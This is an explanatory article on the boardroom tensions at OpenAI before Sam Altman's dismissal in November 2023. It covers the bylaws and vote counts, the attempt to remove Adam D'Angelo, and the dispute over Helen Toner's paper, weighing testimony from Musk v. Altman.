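# Adam D'Angelo and the tensions on OpenAI's board before November 2023

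## Who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, and where the evidence comes from

Adam D'Angelo, the American co-founder of the question-and-answer website Quora, has sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since April 2018. On 17 November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their publicly stated reason, which Fan and Nguyen quote in a Harvard law journal, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. The dismissal followed months of friction among the directors over board appointments and Altman's honesty with them.

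### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity without needing to make money. The work proved expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI launched a for-profit arm under Altman, which went on to raise $13 billion from Microsoft (Fortune, 2023). The nonprofit remained the controlling shareholder, so its directors governed a business with a reported value of $80 billion (Newsday, 2023). An investor as large as Microsoft would normally expect a board seat, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out, but this board answered to a mission rather than to shareholders and did not have to give investors a say.

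An early version of the board's rules is public because charities must register with the state of California. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) came with the bylaws OpenAI had adopted in January 2016. A nonprofit of this kind can have "members" who choose its directors, roughly as shareholders do in a company. At OpenAI the only members were the sitting directors, so they alone could appoint new directors, set the number of seats and remove a colleague, with or without cause. The board could also dismiss the chief executive without cause, subject to any rights in his contract.

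The directors must have changed at least the limit on board size before 2023, because the 2016 text capped the board at seven and OpenAI's tax return for 2020 lists eight directors. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item on an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer, reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Since then, dismissal has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

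### The nine directors of January 2023

D'Angelo was Facebook's first chief technology officer. He had earlier built the initial infrastructure for its news feed, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Adam D'Angelo*. He started Quora in 2009. The most useful record of his time at OpenAI, and of who served with him, is Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber went through the organisation's tax returns and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal. D'Angelo joined the board on 24 April 2018, two months after Musk left it.

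Three of the nine directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman of the board) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology, had joined in September 2021. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, first appears in the tax return for 2018; Loeber found no record of when or how she joined. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the only outside directors still on the board in November 2023.

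The other three, none of them employees either, left within about six months. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, went first. His LinkedIn profile dates his departure to January 2023, though the press reported it only in March. He said he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his investments. He had also co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, which had bothered OpenAI's leaders. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published messages from October 2022 in which Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed because Hoffman had founded a direct competitor while telling Sutskever he could not imagine him objecting. Altman replied with a list of Hoffman's "pros" and "cons". The pros were that Hoffman had backed OpenAI when nobody else would, had been instrumental in the first Microsoft deal and was "generally a good board member". The cons were that he was too fond of collecting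 status and had been careless in this decision. Altman added that OpenAI could now ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors, and Brockman planned to raise such a condition with one prospective investor the next day.

The published messages contain no proposal that Hoffman leave the board, but they show that a director's tie to a competitor was already causing tension three months before he left. It is less clear whether he left willingly. Semafor reported in November 2023 that he had been privately unhappy about leaving, and a reader's comment under Loeber's timeline cites that report to support the stronger claim that Altman forced him out.

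Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI, resigned on 23 March 2023 without a public explanation. Business Insider had reported in 2022 that she had children with Musk, and commentators have speculated that she left either because of that or because of Musk's growing public hostility to OpenAI. Will Hurd, a Republican politician and former CIA officer, resigned on 13 July to run for president. His campaign is enough to explain his departure, since OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, like US tax law, forbids the organisation to intervene in a campaign for any candidate, and having a sitting director run for president would have been at least awkward. He dropped out of the race in October but did not return to the board.

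Soon after Hoffman and Zilis left OpenAI's board, a journalist approached D'Angelo at an AI conference in San Francisco, where he was speaking about Poe, Quora's chatbot product, and asked whether the board was looking for replacements. He said yes and declined to elaborate, according to *OpenAI’s board needs to say something*, a newsletter that The Verge published on 29 November 2023. The search failed, and the board still had six directors by the autumn.

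### Counting votes

Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present carried a motion. When all six directors voted, a motion needed four votes, so three could block it. If the employee directors voted against the outside directors, the result was a tie, and the bylaws gave the chair no casting vote.

The three outside directors needed at least one of the three employee directors to act with them. Three of six is not a quorum, so the employee directors could have stopped any meeting by staying away. In November 2023, the employee who sided with the outside directors was Sutskever. The table applies the majority rule to Loeber's dates and assumes that every director votes.

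| Period in 2023 | Directors in office | Votes to carry a motion | Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hoffman left | 9 | 5 | one vote short |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | one vote short |
| From 23 March, after Zilis left | 7 | 4 | a majority |
| From 13 July, after Hurd left | 6 | 4 | a majority |

Zilis's departure made these four people a majority. Hurd's departure in July made ties possible, so three votes were now enough to block an appointment, but it gave the four no additional power to dismiss anyone. Hurd was still on the board in April, when Altman and Brockman tried to move D'Angelo off it, so there were seven directors and a full vote could not have tied.

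Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. Four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, but a seventh director might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman.

Sutskever described the same change in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial, which the parties can later use as evidence) on 1 October 2025. A lawyer for OpenAI read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article saying, in effect, that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement, and he confirmed it. He said he had been waiting for the condition "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of rapid departures had brought it about. He could not remember who had left or why. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but rejected the word "planning"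 because removal had not been feasible until the departures. If he remembers the length of time correctly, he was already considering it in the autumn of 2022, around the time of the messages about Hoffman, when he would have needed the support of four other directors rather than three.

Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, directors acting as members could remove another director without a meeting or advance notice if as many signed a written consent as would be needed to win a vote with everyone present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures. Dismissing the chief executive required either a board meeting, normally with 48 hours' notice to every director, or the written consent of the whole board. Four directors could therefore have removed the other two and then, as the whole board, dismissed the chief executive by written consent. It is not certain that they did this, or that these clauses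 still applied in 2023. *OpenAI's board needs to say something*, whose writer had read the 2016 bylaws and spoken to people close to the events, concluded that the board was within its rights to act as it did.

### Two meanings of "independent"

In much of the testimony, the "independent directors" are D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who did not work for OpenAI. OpenAI used the term differently. Toner explained in her deposition, in the extracts that Heath published, that Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, "meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI". By that test Altman counted as independent even though he was chief executive, while the two other employees on the board did not. One of them, Sutskever, held vested shares worth about $4 billion in November 2023. OpenAI has kept this usage, and a later list of its directors includes Altman under the heading "Independent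 Directors".

The board had an independent majority only in OpenAI's financial sense, which counted four of the six directors, including Altman, as independent. In the ordinary sense, the board was evenly split. Toner disputed that Altman met even the financial test, because of his position in the OpenAI Startup Fund.

Neither meaning covers a director whose own business deals or competes with OpenAI, which was the complaint against D'Angelo. Loeber argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began work on Poe, because it partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. The 2016 bylaws, however, allowed OpenAI to do business with a director's company if the director disclosed the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approved in good faith, or if the deal was fair to OpenAI.

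### The sources and what they are worth

The first detailed accounts came from journalists relying on unnamed sources. The fullest is a New York Times investigation from December 2023, based on interviews with more than 25 people with knowledge of the events and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Such accounts are written soon after the events and can draw on several camps, but a reader cannot tell whether "two people with knowledge of the situation" were present, or which side they were on. The same article reports that Sutskever told directors he might quit, a claim his lawyer called "categorically false".

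Later evidence includes books and interviews. Keach Hagey wrote the Wall Street Journal article that Sutskever was asked about in his deposition, and she published a biography of Altman the same year. His answers offer a rare check on this sort of reporting. He confirmed her sentence about the board's dynamics but corrected another, which said he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer at the news. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He also said he had not spoken to Hagey, so her account of his state of mind came from someone else.

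Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman. Musk first sued in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August, alleging that OpenAI and its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. OpenAI (2025) replied in its counterclaims that his involvement had been short-lived, and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had refused his demands for control in 2017 and 2018. A magistrate judge ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant to the case, which allowed lawyers to question former directors about it. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley.

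Witnesses under oath have a strong reason not to lie, but they can still forget. Sutskever testified two years after the event and said repeatedly that he did not remember. The lawyers also chose the subjects. Musk's side gained from evidence that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's side gained from evidence that the directors had been hasty. In some of McCauley's published testimony, she simply agrees with a lawyer's description. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Messages written at the time, like those about Hoffman, are not distorted by hindsight, but the parties to the lawsuit chose which ones to present.

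The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and, according to KQED, lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had sent the case to a jury partly because it depended on the witnesses' credibility. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe, and its verdict does not show whether Altman or the directors who dismissed him gave the truer account. As the trial began, Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) predicted correctly, at least for the history of the board, that the disclosures would matter more than the result.

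D'Angelo's own account is largely missing. Heath does not name him among the witnesses whose depositions the court unsealed, though the list is not presented as complete, and he does not appear in the main accounts of the trial testimony. His best-known comment on the dismissal is second-hand. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called him that day to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo answered "No" and spoke only in generalities. *An interview with Quora CEO Adam D'Angelo on adding more AI tools*, by Mehta for TechCrunch in 2024, covers his products and Quora's relationship with OpenAI, but his reasons for the vote have reached the public mainly through Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. He is still a director of OpenAI. In November 2026 he handed the post of Quora's chief executive to John Peacock and became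 executive chair.

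## Sworn testimony on the deadlock over new directors and the attempt to remove D'Angelo

### Candidates for the empty seats

The directors who remained in 2023 wanted to add members to the board but could not agree on whom. Heath names four people the board considered before it dismissed Altman, all specialists in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Jacob Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley, and Ajeya Cotra studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where Toner had once worked. Paul Christiano had led a safety research team at OpenAI. He joined the board of the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) in September 2026.

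Toner said in her deposition that Altman put forward other people, who as far as she could remember generally had "more of a commercial startup background". She accepted a lawyer's suggestion that he was dragging his feet. When the lawyer asked whether Altman's actions had left the board deadlocked over adding a safety expert, she answered that he had "contributed". That is a narrower and more plausible claim than the one in the question, since Altman's candidates did not get onto the board either, so somebody must have been resisting them. McCauley was asked whether Altman's "foot-dragging" was among the incidents that led to his dismissal. She said that the failure to find new independent members and a safety expert had made the directors' existing concerns worse, but she did not repeat the lawyer's phrase.

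A New York Times article by Metz, Mickle and Isaac from the week after the dismissal agrees with them. It reported that the directors had vetted four candidates for one position without reaching agreement, and that this failure had deepened the rift between Altman and Brockman and the rest of the board. These may be the four people on Heath's list, though the article names nobody. The article appeared before Musk sued, so Toner is unlikely to have made up the deadlock to help his case. But it can't be counted as independent corroboration, because the reporters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the board's deliberations, and Toner could have been one of them.

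Each side had an ordinary reason for its preference. Altman said in 2022 that Hoffman had been the director who helped with Microsoft, and nobody had replaced him. The outside directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, but the board's only research scientist, Sutskever, worked for Altman. With three seats empty, the board could have met both aims and kept its balance by appointing one safety expert and one executive together. It did not, which suggests that the directors were thinking about votes as well as expertise.

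It is hard to see the delay as a deliberate plan by Altman, because he lost the most from it, namely his majority. Under the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws, he could have won a vote to appoint a director at any time until Hurd left on 13 July, provided that Brockman, Sutskever, Hurd and (until March) Zilis voted with him. After that date, the same allies could give him only a tie. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the nine original directors as loyal to Altman even without Sutskever, and calls his failure to replace the three who left a "truly epic level of incompetence". The count is Zvi's own judgment, and Sutskever testified that he was already thinking about Altman's removal.

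Altman did not give his side of the search for new directors in the trial testimony that Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge. He said of the old board in general, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings". Zilis was the only 2023 director whose place on the board he discussed at any length.

### Bret Taylor and Will Hurd

One of Altman's candidates was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, whom GeekWire lists as chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. McCauley testified that Altman had recommended several people and viewed Taylor favourably, and that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor. She recalled that Taylor raised possible conflicts of interest in that interview, saying he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. She doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially.

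She qualified almost every part of this with "I think" or "if I recall correctly". She also seems to have been repeating what D'Angelo told his colleagues about the interview, so D'Angelo and Taylor are best placed to confirm it. If she remembered correctly, the objection to Taylor was that he was close to Altman, and Taylor had been open about that closeness. Altman could have raised a milder version of the same objection to Cotra, who worked for Toner's former employer, but it is not known whether he did.

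Her doubts contrast with the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's account of the negotiations after the dismissal, in which the board encouraged Taylor's addition and he "quickly won everyone's approval". Both accounts can be true. By then the directors needed someone Altman would accept, and a candidate with long ties to him may have looked better than he had during the search.

The outside directors' other dispute with Altman over a board seat concerned Will Hurd. Toner testified that after Hurd left to run for president, Altman still expected him to return to the board and suggested making a large contribution to his campaign, which she believed would be several hundred thousand dollars of Altman's own money. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. Heath's summary places the proposal during talks about Hurd joining the board, but Toner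 spoke of him coming back, which would put it after July 2023.

The sum is puzzling, because federal law then limited an individual's gift to a presidential candidate to $3,300 per election. Larger gifts usually go to outside groups that support the candidate, and Toner may have meant one of those. Either way, the objection was strong, because Hurd would have returned as the seventh vote on an evenly divided board just after receiving a great deal of help from the chief executive he was supposed to supervise. Toner took the idea as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". However, Altman told the directors about it beforehand and dropped it when they objected. The episode is therefore better evidence that he thought independence required little than that he wanted to hide things from the board.

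### Altman's email of April 2023

Toner's deposition also gives the fullest account of the attempt to move D'Angelo off the board. She began with the summer of 2022, when OpenAI showed the directors GPT-4, which it released publicly in March 2023. She thought D'Angelo took his duties more seriously and became a more engaged director after that demonstration, because the technology seemed to be advancing.

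Over the following months the board had several conversations about conflicts of interest, since many directors and candidates were involved with other AI companies. According to Toner, the directors decided that a conflict was unacceptable if the person was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI's. Hoffman's company Inflection would have failed this test because it built its own models, while Quora's Poe passed because it offered models trained by OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

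Toner was therefore surprised when Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step off the board. Altman asked whether the others agreed. Toner replied that Poe did not meet the test. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was making communication difficult inside the company. Other directors asked questions about this, though Toner could not remember who had written what.

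She then phoned Altman and argued that if the problem was how D'Angelo communicated with staff, somebody should talk to him about it before the board considered removing him. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo, and the matter seemed to end there.

Toner later learned that the promised conversation had not taken place, or at least not in the form she expected. In her second version, Altman did talk to D'Angelo but did not try to solve the communication problem. He told D'Angelo that the only thing he disliked about Poe was its use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman had no clear reason for wanting D'Angelo gone and were "searching for an excuse" because he had been overseeing the company more actively.

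She testified in 2025, about two years after the events, and some parts of her testimony are much more reliable than others. Altman's email, her reply and Brockman's message were all in writing, and OpenAI's lawyers could have confronted her with the originals, so she is unlikely to be wrong about who proposed the removal or roughly when. Only she and Altman were on the phone call. She knows only second-hand what Altman later told D'Angelo, and she gave two versions of it. D'Angelo could say which is right, but his account is not public.

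Her conclusion about motive is an interpretation, and she had reasons to be suspicious. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report her testimony that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that such experiences led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018 according to the Piedmont Exedra, had a similar view and listed resistance to oversight among her main concerns about Altman. That two directors held this opinion by 2023 is good evidence that it was common among his critics, but weaker evidence that it explains one particular email. The board also does not seem to have tested the explanation on Altman or Brockman. Field and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner acknowledged the directors heard neither man's side before the dismissal.

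### A real conflict or an excuse

At the trial in 2026, Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or having him recuse himself from part of the board's business, because Poe competed with ChatGPT. Toner remembered him giving a different reason in April 2023, which concerned D'Angelo's dealings with staff. The two reasons are compatible, since employees may well hesitate over what to tell a board member who is also a customer and sells a rival product. But competition was Altman's argument at the time, and if Toner's memory is right, Brockman raised D'Angelo's dealings with staff only after she had answered that argument.

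D'Angelo's conflict of interest was real. Quora had opened Poe to the general public in February 2023, two months before Altman's email. It bought access to OpenAI's models and sold a chatbot to much the same people who might pay for ChatGPT. An OpenAI director could expect to hear about unreleased models, prices and product plans that would be valuable to such a business. The test Toner described covered only who trained the models, so it missed this problem. The directors' discussions had also taken place when Poe was new or did not yet exist. Altman may have thought the test no longer fit the facts, and Toner's summary of his email, in which the conflict "had grown too large", is consistent with that.

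Altman's conduct afterwards fits this explanation less well. A chief executive worried about confidential information could have asked the board to change its test or to keep D'Angelo out of discussions about products. In his email, as Toner described it, Altman went straight to removal. If her second version of his talk with D'Angelo is accurate, Altman's remaining complaint was that Poe offered a competitor's models. D'Angelo could have resolved that commercial complaint by dropping Anthropic's models, while keeping all his access to OpenAI's plans. Altman also let the matter rest once Toner objected. He may simply have accepted her argument, but a serious leak of commercial secrets would still have been serious despite her objection.

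The treatment of Shivon Zilis is a useful comparison. Brockman testified that he learned of her children with Musk from the press (Lopatto 2026). Other directors wanted her gone, but she stayed on the board because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever trusted her. Altman told the court that he had kept her partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk, and that it had been "a close call". Her position was not the same as D'Angelo's, because Musk had not yet announced his AI company xAI when she resigned. Still, Altman and Brockman were evidently willing to tolerate a serious conflict of interest in a director they trusted. The directors who wanted Zilis out but defended D'Angelo may have been doing the same for him.

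On this evidence, Poe gave the board a good reason to restrict what D'Angelo saw and voted on, the milder of the two remedies Brockman said he supported. The case for removing him was weaker. D'Angelo has remained on OpenAI's board for the three years since November 2023 while Quora has continued to run Poe, so the company has been able to keep him as a director despite the conflict. Toner's explanation that the real grievance was his closer oversight is plausible. D'Angelo's questions about the OpenAI Startup Fund are an example of such oversight, but her published testimony does not date them, so they may have come after the email. Proving her explanation would require something Altman or Brockman wrote at the time, and the emails Toner described give other reasons.

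### The theory that D'Angelo acted for Quora

After the dismissal, many people cited D'Angelo's conflict of interest to accuse him of helping to remove Altman to protect his own business. Marcus, in *Not consistently candid*, describes this view as "wildly popular" on X. D'Angelo's vote had been necessary for the removal, and the timing also lent the accusation some support. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI announced that users would be able to build their own versions of ChatGPT and offer them in a store. Poe already let users build chatbots, and Quora had begun paying some of their creators only weeks earlier.

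Marcus thinks the theory is wrong. He points out that Altman publicly rejected it once the crisis was over, and he asks whether D'Angelo would have kept his seat if he had had no legitimate reason for his vote. Altman's statement deserves some weight because he was the target of the alleged scheme, but he also had to work with D'Angelo again and had reason to make peace. The argument from D'Angelo's seat is weaker still. According to *OpenAI’s board needs to say something*, Altman and Brockman at first wanted every director who had voted for the dismissal to resign. *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, a Bloomberg article in the Star, reports that the departing directors pushed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that someone on the new board would remember what had happened. He therefore kept his seat as part of the settlement, which does not show that Altman had cleared him.

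The other three votes are better evidence, because Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had no stake in Poe, and Sutskever held OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars. Robertson and colleagues report Toner's account that the process leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. If so, D'Angelo did not start it, and the timing of the product announcement matters much less, because Sutskever's doubts were far older. It is also unclear what Quora stood to gain, since Poe depended on OpenAI's models and a crisis at OpenAI could have disrupted its access to them. None of this rules out a mixed motive, since a director can sincerely believe that a chief executive is dishonest and still find it easier to act because that executive has become a competitor.

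One of D'Angelo's few public remarks from before the dispute concerned OpenAI's purpose. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) quotes a January 2023 Forbes interview in which he said he saw no outcome where OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies, and hoped it could do more good for the world than another corporation of that size. He said this three months before Altman's email, so he did not invent the view to justify his vote. The view would also have suited his business interests, since his own company sold chatbots, though there is no sign that he had that in mind. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article describes all three outside directors as united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans, but it quotes nothing from D'Angelo to support this.

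### What one removal would have changed

In autumn 2023 the board was evenly split between three outside directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) and three directors who were OpenAI employees. If any one of the outside directors had left, the employees would have had a majority of three to two and could have filled the empty seats with people of their choice.

The deadlock fits the April email poorly as an explanation for Altman's behaviour, though it is often taken as one, because Hurd was still on the board and there was no tie to break. Zilis's departure had just given D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever a majority together, and without D'Angelo the other three would have been only half of a board of six. But Altman would have acted for that reason only if he already suspected Sutskever, and in that case he could not have counted on the four votes he needed to remove D'Angelo against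 his will.

Even in the autumn, a three-to-two majority would have helped Altman only while Sutskever stayed on his side. If Sutskever had joined the two remaining outside directors, the three of them could have dismissed Altman from the five-member board. Removing a director for an excellent reason would have produced the same majority, so the vote count can show what Altman stood to gain but not why he acted. It also explains why the outside directors had so much at stake in October, when Altman began to press for Toner's removal.

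## Helen Toner's published paper and the conflicting accounts of the dispute over it

Metz and colleagues reported that Altman tried to push Toner off the board because he thought a research paper she had co-written was critical of OpenAI. The paper, published in October 2023, is public, but the conversations that followed are much harder to check. Reporters saw one email that Altman sent to colleagues, and almost everything else comes from the memories of people who had by then fallen out.

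### The paper and its passage on OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) wrote *Decoding Intentions* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner's employer. It examines how governments can tell whether a rival state or a company is sincere about its plans for AI. A promise alone is weak evidence because an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. The paper therefore focuses on "costly signals", meaning words or actions that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. The executive summary lists four kinds of costly signal.

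| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Suffers if it breaks a commitment made in public | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Pays from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Pays in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but can recover some of it later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

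The paper applies these ideas to three case studies: military AI, governments' efforts to build democratic values into the technology, and private companies' release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The passage that angered Altman is in the third. The executive summary mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and a one-page version, CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, is mostly advice to policymakers, such as practising these signals in exercises with allies and competitor nations. That December, Daniels took up the same theme in an op-ed about President Biden's executive order on AI; CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises the op-ed.

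"Decoding Intentions" compared OpenAI with Anthropic in its case study on companies. OpenAI had published a "system card" alongside GPT-4 that described the model's risks and the company's safety testing. The paper said that researchers had received the card well, but that it seemed to have been less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. The paper called this "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, data labelers' working conditions, and how easily users could get around its safety controls.

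Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The authors thought this showed Anthropic was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have spurred, and they counted the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They also accepted that Anthropic's motive was to promote good industry norms rather than to win more of the market later. That was a generous reading for a paper about testing stated intentions, since a young company can have other reasons to delay a release.

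The paper did criticise OpenAI and praise a competitor, but the criticism was fairly mild. The companies cutting corners in that sentence were OpenAI's competitors. Toner and her co-authors also offered an innocent reason why OpenAI had not published such detailed safety tests for ChatGPT, which was that its customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. They introduced this reason with the word "presumably". As a director, Toner could have asked OpenAI, so they were probably working from public information and not from anything she had learned on the board.

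### Altman's objection

In his email, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He called it dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. He said he had reprimanded Toner and did not feel they were "on the same page" about the damage. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about the public's difficulty in understanding the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI.

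Her description fits most of the paper, but it doesn't answer Altman's point, because a short passage in a long academic work can still do harm. His argument about the FTC is harder to assess because accounts of the investigation differ. Metz and colleagues wrote that it concerned the data OpenAI used to build its technology, while Futurism wrote that it concerned a leak of users' personal information. The paper has little to do with either. The sentence about copyright and data workers comes closest, but it repeats criticism others had already made. The FTC would have learned almost nothing from it, although a government lawyer might still have wanted to quote one of OpenAI's own directors.

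The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article gives a friendlier version of the conversation. Altman phoned Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems". She replied that it was merely academic but offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted. He later told OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her. If this is right, Toner had some reason to think the matter was closed. "Reprimanded" is also a strange word for a chief executive to use about a director, since the board supervised him and he had no authority to discipline its members.

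### Whether Toner should have published it

OpenAI's unusual structure helps Toner's case. OpenAI had said on its website that its directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", whereas a director of an ordinary company who publicly praises a competitor may be harming the shareholders she is supposed to serve. Toner was also working on AI policy at Georgetown while she served on the board, so her colleagues could expect her to sometimes write about the leading AI companies.

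Some arguments against Toner are reasonable too. A director who dislikes how her company releases products can question its executives, put the subject on the board's agenda and vote. If she criticises the company in print instead, readers are likely to assume she has inside knowledge, even if she used none. Toner could also have left the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic to her two co-authors.

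Sutskever's opinion is useful because he voted to dismiss Altman and had little reason to take Altman's side over the paper. In his 2025 deposition he called it "a strange thing for her to do" and said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He could not recall what the criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic. He therefore seems to have objected to a director praising a rival at all, and his objection is little help in judging whether the passage was fair.

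In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested a connection between Toner and Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Open Philanthropy, where Toner had once worked, and about Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with it and is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. This is weak evidence of bias, because it depends on Toner's former employer and Karnofsky's marriage, and the paper had two other authors.

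On balance, Toner was entitled to publish the paper, but it would have been unwise to put her name to that comparison without at least warning the board, and it is not known whether she did. A rule about directors' outside publications would have dealt with the problem. Her colleagues could still remove her, since the 2016 bylaws required only enough votes.

### The attempt to remove her

Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave, and that "at least at one point" he expressed support. A person involved in the conversations likewise told Metz and colleagues in 2023 that senior leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed removing her. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had also supported her removal. He did not specify a reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, which does not say when he supported it, so he may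 have wanted her gone before the paper appeared.

Some people at OpenAI also distrusted Toner because of her ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to press reports from that November, the movement had become a source of tension inside the company, especially after a jury convicted its most famous supporter, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, quotes a similar complaint from outside the company after Altman's dismissal, in which the investor Vinod Khosla criticized the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The paper could therefore have been a convenient occasion to remove someone whom some people at the company already disliked, though Altman's email gives no sign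 of this.

Sutskever supported removing Toner even though he was already considering Altman's removal and would need her vote for it. He probably meant what he told Altman and changed his mind about Toner afterwards, since he still thought the paper improper two years later, when he had nothing left to hide. He may instead have agreed with Altman to hide his own position.

### The statement attributed to McCauley

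Even with Sutskever's support, Altman and Brockman were one vote short of removing Toner. McCauley could have provided that vote, so it mattered a great deal whether she wanted Toner removed.

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article, people with knowledge of the conversations said that Altman called other board members and told them McCauley wanted Toner removed. When directors later asked McCauley about it, she said it was "absolutely false". Field and Lopatto, reporting from the trial, summarised testimony that Altman told Sutskever another board member had suggested Toner resign, and that the board member denied saying it. They refer to the member only as "she", but McCauley was the only woman on the board besides Toner.

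These versions differ over whether Altman spoke to several directors or only to Sutskever, and over whether McCauley supposedly wanted Toner to be removed or to resign. Ordinary lapses of memory could explain such small differences, and Sutskever may have been one of several people Altman called. McCauley confirmed the incident under oath in her deposition but added hardly any detail. In the extracts that Heath published, she answered yes when a lawyer asked whether the incidents behind Altman's dismissal included his "misrepresentation" about her allegedly saying that Toner should "obviously leave the board", so the quoted wording is the lawyer's.

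Toner made the accusation in stronger terms in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that after the paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" about her. The Verge covered the interview in *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. She is a weaker witness on this point than McCauley or Sutskever, because the conversations were about her and she was apparently not present.

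An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the story, telling the New York Times that McCauley's denial "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but did not explain what Altman recalled. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, in which a source familiar with the events accused Altman of setting directors against each other to force Toner out. In the same article, a person familiar with Altman's perspective replied that Altman accepted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

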